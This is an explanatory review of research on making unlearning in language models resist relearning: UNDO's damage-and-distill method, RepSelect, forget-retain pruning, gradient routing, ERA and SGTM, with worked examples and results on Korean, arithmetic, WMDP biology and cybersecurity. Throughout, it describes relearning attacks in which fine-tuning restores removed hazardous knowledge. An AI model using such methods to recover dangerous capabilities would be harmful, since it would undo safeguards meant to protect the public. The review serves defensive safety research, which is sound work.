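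None of these 2026 papers repeats the experiment with fresh weights, so the evidence that a randomly initialized student leaves the capability behind still appears to come from one group, working with models of 100 million and 300 million parameters. Testing this on a larger model would take close to a second pretraining run, which probably explains why others have kept their existing weights.

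## Can a model be partly damaged and repaired instead of fully replaced?

Distilling an unlearned model into random weights takes about as many update steps as the original training run. Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model and distillation repairs it. Heavier damage takes longer to repair but leaves a model that relearns more slowly, so a developer can choose how much compute to use for added robustness.

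### How the damage works

The procedure is as follows.

1. Unlearn the capability in the reference model with an ordinary method such as MaxEnt.
2. Copy the unlearned model, shrink every weight in the copy and add a little random noise.
3. Distill the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy, using unlabelled pretraining data and the forward KL loss.

The second step follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

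The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each old weight removed from the copy. $N$ is random noise from Xavier initialization, a standard way to set a new network's starting weights, and β scales the noise.

Take a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The old weight contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the noise contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012, so the new weight is 0.212. Other settings give the same weight other values:

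| α | β | New weight | What the student starts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.5 | An exact copy of the unlearned model |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | The same model with every weight a quarter smaller |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.212 | A heavily shrunken model with a little noise |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Pure noise at a tenth of the usual size |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | An ordinary random network |

At α = 0 the student already matches its teacher, so distillation has nothing to correct and the result is plain unlearning. At α = β = 1 nothing of the old model remains, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. (The closeness of 0.212 and 0.2 is an accident of the example, since the first value is mostly old weight and the second is all noise.)

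At the setting with α = 0.6, shrinking takes 0.3 off the weight and the noise adds back only 0.012. Shrinking alone is enough to break a language model, because it doesn't scale all the model's computations by the same factor. Attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, come from multiplying two sets of numbers that both depend on shrunken weights. If the inputs stayed the same, the scores would fall to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of their old size, and the model would spread its attention much more evenly.

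Shrinking the weights in a matrix keeps the ratio between any two of them the same, apart from the noise, so the old pattern remains in a fainter form. This probably explains why light damage gives little protection. The unlearned model is a perfect solution to the distillation problem, so if the student starts close to it, repair may lead back to it and restore the hidden capability.

Distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the unlearned teacher's retain performance or after one pass over the pretraining data, whichever comes first. Because the target is set relative to the unlearned teacher, any loss from the repair adds to the loss from unlearning. In the arithmetic setting, the MaxEnt teacher got 79.5% of addition and subtraction questions right, so a student could stop at about 75.5%.

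### How robustness and compute rise with α

To put different models on one scale, Lee and colleagues defined robustness as

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn only}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearn only}}}$$

where $P$ is each model's performance on the forget capability under the relearning attack. Suppose that after the attack the unlearned model gets 80% of multiplication questions right, the filtered model gets 50% and the UNDO model gets 65%. The UNDO model then scores (65 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the damage and repair achieved nothing beyond ordinary unlearning, and a score of 1 means that the model relearned no faster than one that never saw the forget data.

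The score is specific to one attack, here 500 steps of fine-tuning at the attacker's best learning rate. With enough forget data, the filtered model would also learn the capability, so the gap in the denominator would close and the score would no longer be very informative.

"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" measures compute as the number of UNDO training steps divided by the number needed to train the filtered model. This leaves out the original pretraining run, which is fair for a developer who already has a finished model. It also counts a distillation step the same as an ordinary training step, although distillation has to run the teacher as well.

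The experiments covered eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1 and five random seeds. In both settings, more damage (a higher α) made the model more robust but took more compute to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning. For multiplication and division, robustness rose more steeply at first, but relearning slowed meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness using 60–80% of that model's compute.

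Intermediate values of α are less attractive. At α = 0.6, the repair needed about 35% of the pretraining data in the language setting and about 20% in arithmetic. Reaching half of the filtered model's robustness takes roughly 30% of that model's compute, enough that readers of the team's forum post have argued for alternatives that use less compute.

The noise scale β mattered much less than α. Lee and colleagues crossed four values of α with four of β (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0) in the language setting and repaired every model to within 5% of its teacher's performance. Raising α flattened the relearning curves and usually required more distillation steps, while changing β had little effect on either. Full-strength noise helped somewhat at α = 0.1, where shrinking the weights by a tenth barely damages the model. At higher values of α, the smaller noise scales did as well as β = 1.0 or better.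 This fits the formula, because once shrinking has broken the network, a little extra noise does little further damage.

The team also tried adding the noise in several smaller rounds. Adding it all at once made distillation faster for the same robustness, though they didn't test this thoroughly.

### Comparison with SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL

Several other methods try to make unlearning robust without rebuilding the model. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is meant to find weights at which unlearning still holds after a small change. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most hurts the unlearning objective, then lowers the loss at the shifted point. RepNoise combines unlearning with a term that pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards random noise. UNDIAL uses self-distillation and keeps the original weights.

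Lee and colleagues compared all of these with UNDO at α = 0.6 in the language and arithmetic settings. They tuned the other methods over a reasonable range, trying eight perturbation sizes for SAM, eight configurations of RepNoise and twelve learning rates for UNDIAL. For UNDO, they varied the retain threshold to get several points on the trade-off between retaining and forgetting.

GradDiff and MaxEnt, which take little compute, had good trade-offs before any attack but got worse quickly once relearning began. After 40 steps, and more clearly after 500, SAM and RepNoise had also lost much of their effect. UNDO kept its forget performance low at each attack strength and came closest to the filtered model. SAM probably declined because it protects only a small neighbourhood of the weights, and a long attack can move outside it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also found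 that SAM's gains varied across settings and often came with worse general performance.

The methods didn't use equal amounts of compute, though. GradDiff and MaxEnt ran for at most 100 steps in these settings, while UNDO repaired its student on a fifth to a third of the pretraining data. The result is good evidence that the extra training adds robustness the other methods lack, but it doesn't show which method would work best with limited compute.

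### The test on Gemma-2-2B

The Korean and arithmetic experiments used small models whose full pretraining data was available. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP measures from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with over two billion parameters.

WMDP's forget and retain texts differ in many superficial ways, so a method can achieve a low loss by learning to tell them apart without forgetting what the questions test. The team therefore had a Gemini model write questions and answers from both sets in the same format. They unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU, damaged the resulting model with α = 0.25 and β = 0, and repaired it on a mixture of educational web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic chat data.

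The attacks were more varied than before, with seven settings by Lee and colleagues' count, though their appendix lists eight. Some used the WMDP texts and others the question-and-answer version, with half or a quarter of the data coming from the forget set. Passage length and learning rate also varied. Some attacks slightly damaged the weights before relearning, using UNDO's formula with α = 0.05. This made RepNoise much easier to reverse, even though it had resisted other attacks better. A defence that fails after so little damage probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

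UNDO slowed relearning in all four combinations of topic and unlearning method. But its models scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and adjusting for this loss removed most of the advantage. In the trade-off between robustness and general ability, UNDO was among the best methods for biology and competitive for cybersecurity, but other methods did similarly well. A model that has lost some general ability may do worse on WMDP for that reason alone, so it is hard to attribute the slower relearning entirely to removing the knowledge.

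The low α was a consequence of how badly repair went at higher values:

| α (with β = 0) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the model with α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well in the smaller experiments, was performing at chance.

Lee and colleagues blame the amount of repair data. They distilled Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion Google trained it on. The Korean model, with about a twentieth of Gemma's parameters, needed about 700 million tokens at α = 0.6, or 35% of its two billion training tokens. If the same 35% applied to Gemma, it would need 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what it received. Lee and colleagues also suggest that Google's pretraining data may cover more topics than their substitute did.

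This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Nobody has shown that more data would restore a heavily damaged Gemma, or that the restored model would still resist relearning. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its coverage. Repairing the same damaged model with several different amounts of data would have been a first step. Without a filtered Gemma for comparison, the robustness score used in the smaller settings can't be computed, and it is unclear how close any of these models came to real removal.

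More repair could make the model less resistant to relearning. A longer distillation run exposes the student to more of the teacher's predictions, including those on ordinary biology, where unlearning may have missed some dangerous knowledge. The team ran into a similar problem in a side experiment. They unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled that model into another small one, which then relearned quickly. Trees come up in many kinds of children's stories, so they are harder to isolate than Korean, and dangerous biology may be more like trees in this respect.

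### Does robust unlearning need damage?

One member of the team has since drawn the much broader conclusion that training a network to predict text does not push it to store a capability in a separate part. In this view, the weights are a compressed record of everything that was useful for prediction, and the same weights support many behaviors. Ordinary unlearning barely changes them, which is why fine-tuning undoes it so quickly.

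On this view, robustly removing a capability requires rebuilding that shared structure, and the compute needed should be proportional to how much of the structure has to change. Looking for a robust unlearning method that uses little compute may therefore be misguided, at least until researchers have large sparse-weight models they can fully interpret. Substantial damage would be necessary but not sufficient. The amount needed would depend on the model's size, how long it trained and the kind of capability, and a developer would still have to test the result with relearning attacks.

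The oracle-matching experiment supports the first half of this argument, since even a model with perfect outputs relearned fast. The steady rise of robustness with α supports it too. But UNDO damages all the weights in the same proportion. If a capability depended mainly on a tenth of the weights, uniform damage would still have to affect all of them to damage that tenth, and the results might look the same. The α sweep therefore shows that uniform damage has to be large, but not that any successful damage has to be. Several readers of the team's work suggested aiming the noise at the weights that matter most for the capability. The team agreed that this was promising but hasn't reported a test.

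"Substantial" can also mean how far the weights move or how much ability the model loses. *Distance Is Not Enough* examines the first across 30 unlearned checkpoints that still worked properly. The rank correlation between distance moved and recovery under attack was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved further always recovered less. Recovery had a correlation of −0.78 with a score that rises when the change falls on weights important for forget text and drops when it falls on weights important for retain text.

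There may also be no amount of damage that guarantees robustness. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a model that meets the strict definition of removal, with no information about the forgotten answer in its weights, but still recovers in a single fine-tuning step. It adds that two models with the same information can recover at different speeds, because recovery also depends on training order and on changes to the weights that don't affect the outputs. In a simple network, for example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave every output the same while changing the effect of each fine-tuning step.

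UNDO deliberately changes the scale of the weights, so part of the slower relearning could come from the new scale rather than from lost knowledge. The search over ten learning rates makes this less likely, because a badly scaled model should mostly need a different step size, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Methods that change less

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) contradicts the damage argument more directly. It compared 50 unlearning runs that all faced the same fine-tuning attack, and divided each run at the point where the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. Unlearning before that point survived the attack, while unlearning after it was usually reversible. This suggests that damage to general ability is a sign that unlearning will not survive fine-tuning.

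The two findings are compatible because UNDO's damage is temporary, and its repair restores only the behavior the teacher still shows. Ordinary unlearning leaves the damage in the finished model, where fine-tuning can repair it and may bring back the forgotten answers along with everything else.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer a more detailed explanation and present their results as an answer to Lee and colleagues' doubts. They found that the strongest directions in a model's activations on forget text, meaning those along which the activations vary most, are mostly shared with ordinary text. On WMDP biology, these directions corresponded to words like "virus", "RNA" and even "the", while weaker ones responded to narrow topics such as a particular technique for engineering viruses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions accounted for 36.4% of the variation in activations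 on retain text.

They then simulated an attack with 50 steps of fine-tuning. Within the directions they analysed, 34% of the attacker's weight change fell in the top 50. For four common unlearning methods, the share was between 33% and 41%, so these methods were editing the same directions that fine-tuning restores most readily. For RepSelect, their own method, the share was about 6%.

RepSelect first trains a temporary add-on (LoRA) on the forget set, so that the unwanted behavior appears while the update is being calculated. It then collects the gradient of the unlearning loss over the whole forget set, finds its strongest directions and weakens them, applies one update, and throws the add-on away. The formula for weakening an activation $a$ is

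$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

where the $v_i$ are the $k$ strongest directions (512 by default), $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of each, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of those strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its component, and the weakest keeps all of it. RepSelect treats the output side of the gradient in the same way. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes and needs no repair phase.

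They tested RepSelect on three models of roughly 8 to 16 billion parameters and five forget sets. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. RepSelect stayed within 1–2% of the original models on MMLU. The attacker fine-tuned for ten passes on held-out harmful examples, and the researchers measured the probability of correct or harmful answers on others. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect's reduction in that probability was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's. On biology with Llama-3.1-8B, the attack raised the probability only from 0.017 after unlearning to 0.033. An attacker who knew how the method worked and targeted the directions it had edited recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

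The 4-to-40 ratio makes the method look better than it is. Under such a strict limit, competitors like NPO and RMU hardly unlearned any biology, so the ratio divides RepSelect's reduction by a number close to zero. In absolute terms, the gain was sometimes small. On abusive text about animals, the model still had 87% of its original per-token probability after the attack. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds over a long answer, making a 50-token reply about a thousand times less likely, but that gives little protection if the attacker can ask again or train for longer.

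The biology attack used 282 held-out examples, including several paraphrases of the same facts. It was much smaller than the attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 305 million tokens. This difference matters less than it seems, because the test examples were separate and more training on other facts would teach the model little about them. But a larger and more varied attack might recover more of the remaining knowledge.

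*Distance Is Not Enough* deletes the weights that are much more active on forget text than on retain text. An attacker who has only retain data can barely change these weights, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. On Qwen2.5-14B, this forget-retain pruning (FRP) lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%. After an attack with retain data, accuracy was 41.7% with FRP, while with RMU it rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. But even though FRP deletes only selected weights, it lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8% and moved the weights about 17 times as far as RMU did.

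Other attempts have been tested on narrower ground:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* edits the weaker components of the model's activations, much as RepSelect does. It improved on CIR with little or no loss on MMLU, and it found that CIR alone still allowed some recovery, which weakens CIR's claim that undisruptive unlearning is robust.
- *SHRED* needs no retain set. After a relearning attack, its score on a measure of the forgotten knowledge rose by 0.15, against 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. The score of a model retrained without the forgotten material rose by only 0.05.
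- *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends the weights with random starting values, which is close to UNDO's second step. Its results are for image classifiers, so they say little about language models.

Sondej and colleagues left UNDO out of their comparison because they consider distillation into new weights a solution that takes much more compute. They also had no model trained on filtered data to show how slowly a model without the knowledge would learn it. RepSelect is therefore good evidence that a careful edit can resist a modest attack with almost no downside, but it doesn't yet show that such an edit can resist relearning as well as the heavy damage Lee and colleagues applied to their smaller models.

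## How can training confine chosen knowledge to parameters that can be deleted?

UNDO and RepSelect both start from a finished model, in which training has already mixed the unwanted knowledge with everything else. Localization tries to prevent this mixing. A developer sets some parameters aside, arranges training so that forget data changes only those, and ablates them (sets them to zero) at the end. If this works, the developer doesn't have to search for the knowledge afterwards, having chosen where it would go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the main technique for doing this.

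### How gradient routing works

A network learns from each example in two passes. The forward pass computes a prediction and its loss. The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts from the loss and computes, layer by layer, how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These derivatives make up the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass, multiplying the derivatives at chosen points by a mask, a set of numbers that the developer picks according to the kind of example.

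Cloud and colleagues define this on a graph of the network's calculations, in which each node $v$ is an intermediate value that feeds into later nodes $u$. For a single example, write $g_v$ for the routed derivative of the loss with respect to $v$. Then

$$g_v = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, g_u\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

where the sum covers every node $u$ that $v$ feeds into, and $\alpha_{vu}$ is the mask's value on the connection from $v$ to $u$ for that example. The calculation starts at the loss itself, where the derivative is 1. If every α is 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the connection, so nothing earlier in the network learns from the example through it. A fraction weakens the update, and a negative value reverses it, so that the example pushes the weights in the opposite direction from normal learning.

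In PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, this takes one line per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the backward pass treat them as constants. The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask, so the prediction stays the same. Only the first term carries a gradient, and the mask scales it. Cloud and colleagues masked the outputs of a few layers, using one mask for each group of data, such as forget and retain.

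An earlier design, DEMix, also gives each kind of text its own part of the network, but only that part runs on that text. With gradient routing, the whole network runs on every example, and only the learning is separate. There is therefore less pressure on the kept weights to learn what the set-aside weights already supply, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model on educational web pages and routed a single word, "California", to one of the numbers that the layers pass to each other. After training, the words most closely tied to that number were "California" and its variants, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, none of which they had routed. Changing that number while the model ran made the model write about California.

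### One update in a two-weight model

Suppose a model predicts $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 0.5 and a loss of half the squared error. The gradient for each weight is then the error, $\hat{y} - y$, times its input. A forget example has inputs (1, 1) and the correct answer 3. The model predicts 1, so the error is −2 and both weights get a gradient of −2. With a learning rate of 0.25, each weight would rise by 0.5.

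| | Ordinary training | Gradient routing to $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Gradient after masking | −2, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Weights after the update | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 |
| Prediction after the update | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Weights after deleting $w_2$ | 1.0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Prediction after deleting $w_2$ | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The routed model learned from the example, since its prediction moved from 1 to 1.5. But $w_1$ did not change, so deletion removes everything it learned. Under ordinary training, half of the change remains in $w_1$ after deletion.

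This is guaranteed only for a single update. For example, the starting weights exactly predict the correct answer, 1.5, for a retain example with inputs (2, 1). Once the forget example has raised $w_2$ to 1.0, the model predicts 2.0 instead. An ordinary update on the retain example then lowers $w_1$ from 0.5 to 0.25 to correct the error. This change would not have happened without the forget example, which has therefore influenced $w_1$ through the prediction.

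Deleting $w_2$ also hurts performance on the retain example. With $w_1$ at its original 0.5, the model predicts 1.0 instead of 1.5, because $w_2$ contributed to that prediction too. The same problem occurred in the language-model experiments.

Even a perfect mask can't guarantee that the kept weights lack the ability. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them, routing the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the 5–9 half. Its average pixel error was 0.08 on 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4, so the separation worked, but the gap disappeared without a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small. When they trained an ordinary network only on 5–9 with no penalty, a new decoder could reconstruct 0–4 from its code just as well. The strokes that make up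 a 9 also make up a 4, and much of what a model learns from permitted biology is probably also useful for forbidden biology.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For unlearning in language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA):

1. Expand: add randomly initialized neurons to some of the model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch, and use masks so that chosen tokens in forget text mostly update the new neurons.
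3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

They chose MLP layers because earlier research had found factual knowledge there. When they tried attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), deletion harmed retained performance more.

In the main test, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple children's stories written by a language model. Any story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland counted as forget data, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP layers. The strength of routing for each token depended on how much more common the token was in forget stories than in others. The last column below, calculated from their settings, gives the size of the update that each token made to the original neurons when it appeared in a forget story, where 1 is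 a normal update.

| Token | Per 10,000 tokens of forget stories | Per 10,000 tokens of other stories | Update to the original neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 99.5 | 0.0 | −0.75 |
| bird | 73.1 | 18.7 | 0.27 |
| flew | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| find | 19.9 | 9.3 | 0.85 |
| water | 5.2 | 8.3 | 0.99 |

The negative value means that "tree" trained the original neurons against predicting the word. This is a weighted form of gradient ascent, so the higher forget loss after deletion might come from making a few words less likely and not from removing knowledge. Cloud and colleagues had the same worry. In preliminary measurements, they compared the ERA model with a model trained without the forget stories. The ERA model had a higher loss on the forget tokens they had not routed and a lower loss on the ones they had. This is the opposite of what they would expect if the higher forget loss came from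 pushing down the routed words, though they say the learning dynamics are still an open question.

The repair used 64 retain stories and usually took two steps or fewer. Deleting the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing barely changed it, so the effect came from the routing. When every forget story was labeled, the conventional method RMU produced the highest forget loss right after unlearning, but a model trained on filtered data resisted relearning best. ERA did better than filtering when some forget stories were unlabeled.

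ERA's retain loss rose in proportion to the amount of data routed. The paper's samples, which come from models trained on four times as many stories, illustrate the effect. The ERA model started a story about a kind girl named Lily quite well, but then wrote that the characters found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", almost certainly omitting the word "tree". When the prompt mentioned an oak tree, the model's sentences became incoherent. The filtered model, which had never read a story about trees, continued the same prompt fluently, treating the oak as a character called Bob.

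### The virology test

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in a larger, 0.7-billion-parameter model, trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text plus about half of the WMDP biology forget set. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "COVID", "bacteria", "cell" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The mask for the other neurons was practically zero, so those neurons learned almost nothing from the routed tokens. Then they set those 80 neurons in each of the eight layers to zero.

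| Text | Loss before deletion | Loss after deletion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 1.687 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 1.638 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 1.939 |

The increase on the biology papers barely changes when the 20 tokens are left out, so deletion did more than make the model worse at predicting a short list of words. But it hurt the model more on general text, where the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token fell about sevenfold, compared with a little over fivefold on the biology papers. The model evidently relied heavily on the deleted neurons for general text too, so deletion alone doesn't show that they held virology in particular.

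That evidence comes from losses measured after the repair and a tiny relearning test on two WMDP papers. The repair was 32 steps of fine-tuning on general web text (about 4 million tokens). Afterward, the general loss was within 0.03 of its starting value, but the biology loss was still 0.18 above its own. We have no figures from between the repair and the relearning test, so we can't tell how much of the 1.687 the repair alone undid.

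ERA doesn't stop retain text from using the new neurons. Masks apply only to routed tokens, so all other tokens run through and update the whole network. The original weights therefore come to rely on neurons that will later be deleted, much as the retain example relied on $w_2$. The results also depend heavily on which data the developer routes, where it goes and how strong the masks are, which Cloud and colleagues list as a limitation. Routing by token ignores context too, so the word "cell" is treated the same way in a paper on influenza and in an article about prisons.

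### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues changed the method in ways that address several of these weaknesses. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), sets aside some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block of the model and assigns them to the forget topic. Everything else, including the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), normally belongs to the retain side. They label whole documents instead of tokens and sort them into three classes, each with its own training rule:

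| Class of document | Forward pass | Backward pass | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently forget | Normal | Gradients of the retain weights set to zero | Forget weights only |
| Confidently retain | Forget weights set to zero | Normal | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Normal | Normal | All weights |

The rule for retain documents is the main addition. It trains the model to work without the weights that will be deleted. In the two-weight model, this means switching off $w_2$ while processing the retain example. The prediction is then 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 instead of 1.5, and the update raises $w_1$ from 0.5 to 0.75, which gives exactly 1.5 without $w_2$. Changes that the forget example made to $w_2$ therefore cannot affect this update. Only some of the retain data needs this treatment. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, 10% of the non-biology articles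 went into the retain class and the rest stayed unlabelled.

SGTM also applies its mask at a different point. The earlier method masks the gradients of activations, while SGTM masks the gradients of the weights themselves. An MLP layer first computes hidden values $h = \sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and then an output $W_2 h$. If $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, the gradients for the two weight matrices are

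$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = \delta\, h^\top \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \left(W_2^\top \delta \odot \sigma'(W_1 x)\right) x^\top$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The earlier method places its mask on $h$, so for neurons outside the forget part it sets the entries of $W_2^\top\delta$ to zero. This stops forget text from changing their weights in $W_1$. But the formula for $W_2$ doesn't contain $W_2^\top\delta$, so the weights that carry those neurons' values onward still receive a full update from forget text, and developers keep those weights when they delete the forget part. The output weights of the attention heads have the same gap. The earlier method also masked only some layers, and all the others could learn freely from forget text.

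Masking activations also distorts the updates to earlier layers, including updates to weights that are supposed to learn the forget topic. The error signal for those layers passes back through $h$, and the mask zeroes part of it. SGTM instead computes every gradient normally and zeroes those for the retain weights just before the optimizer runs, so the forget weights get the same gradients they would without a mask.

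Shilov and colleagues tested this explanation on Wikipedia by comparing SGTM with variants that let forget text update the output weights. The variants ended with a better loss on other topics but a worse trade-off between that loss and the loss on biology, as we would expect if knowledge was escaping through those weights. The original version of gradient routing did much worse. By the end of training, its losses on biology and on other topics were about what a model trained on filtered data had reached after a fifth of its run. However, it used the same number of set-aside heads and neurons as SGTM, and gradient routing is sensitive to such settings, so tuning it separately might have narrowed the gap. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler worked on both papers, so the team testing the original method at least included people who had helped develop it.

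### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The first SGTM experiment reused the children's stories, along with a Spanish translation by Claude 3 Haiku. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of both languages and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each block, the forget part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons, or about 3% of each. They labelled the Spanish stories as forget data and a quarter of the English stories as retain data, and left the rest of the English unlabelled. They let both languages update the embeddings because Spanish has so many words of its own.

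A model can have a very high loss after deletion just because it gives Spanish words extremely low probabilities, as GradDiff teachers did with Korean. To rule this out, the researchers adjusted every finished model, including the filtered ones, before measuring it. They trained one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's score everywhere, weighting English a hundred times as heavily as Spanish. The adjustment can undo a blanket suppression of Spanish words, but it can't teach grammar or which word comes next.

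SGTM beat the original gradient routing at every rate of labelling error tested, with a lower loss on English and a higher loss on Spanish. The comparison with filtering was more mixed. When 1% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, SGTM's Spanish loss at the end of training almost matched that of a model that had seen no Spanish. Its English loss was slightly higher than that of a filtered model, which was trained on the same data without the labelled 99% of the Spanish, and about equal to the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training. At any given English loss, though, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model.

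### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The experiment on removing biology from the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model is more informative than the one on Spanish, because Spanish is easy to tell from English. Shilov and colleagues trained the model on 3.7 billion tokens. They labeled each article with whichever of 64 topics Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The forget part was again 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons and one attention head in 32.

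They did not add artificial labelling errors because the data already contained real ones. For example, an article on a disease may be labelled as medicine but still explain a good deal of biology. They compared SGTM with the two filtered models from their relearning test. The weak filter had removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter had also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

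All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data got more training on the remaining topics. Shilov and colleagues measured the loss on held-out biology articles, the three related subjects, and general topics such as culture, geography and history.

Models trained with either filter ended with a lower loss on general topics than an unfiltered model, because they had trained on more text about those topics. SGTM's loss on general topics ended slightly above the unfiltered model's, equivalent to training with slightly less compute. But when Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints from throughout training at equal loss on general topics, SGTM always had a higher loss on biology than either filter.

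The methods differ most clearly on related subjects. The weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, made the model somewhat worse at medicine and chemistry, and the strict filter made it much worse. SGTM's loss on these subjects was between the two filters' losses, while its loss on biology was higher than either's. The SGTM model evidently learned medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter removed, and learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did. This is hard to achieve by filtering, which keeps or drops each document whole.

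SGTM raised the loss on a broad range of individual biology tokens, which suggests that the higher average loss does not come from a few very bad predictions among many good ones. Repeating the experiment with military history in place of biology produced much the same trade-off.

The more serious reservation is that the model had learned little biology even before deletion. With the forget weights still in place, its loss on biology only matched that of an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. One head and 64 neurons per block were apparently too few for the model to learn much from biology articles, so a large part of SGTM's success came from never learning biology well. This matters little to a developer who only wants a model without the knowledge, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that the training collects knowledge in a known place. Shilov and colleagues also tried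 a looser version that had four times as many forget neurons and let biology articles update the embeddings and MLP output weights as well. Before deletion, this version was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute, and after deletion it was as good as one trained with 12%, so the deleted weights clearly held much of the knowledge.

Like the stories model, the Wikipedia model is far smaller than those that developers release. It is too small for a test like WMDP to be informative, so all the evidence comes from losses. Larger experiments have begun, but they aim to catch bad behavior that fine-tuning introduces. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the expand-route-ablate procedure with removable add-on weights during fine-tuning, in models of 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning (training by trial and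 reward) and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, the largest earlier gradient-routing experiment used a model of 5 billion parameters. Because the add-ons target behavior learned in fine-tuning, the results are little evidence of how well the method works on knowledge a model picked up in pretraining.

### Finding the parameters after training

Gradient routing and SGTM both require training a model from scratch. Finding and deleting the parameters that hold unwanted knowledge in a finished model would be far more convenient, and researchers have tried to do this for years. But Cloud and colleagues point to earlier work in which models that had lost a concept through pruning (deleting selected neurons or weights) quickly relearned it. They suggest that finding the exact part of a network responsible for a task is very hard after training, since research that tries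 to do so has had modest results.

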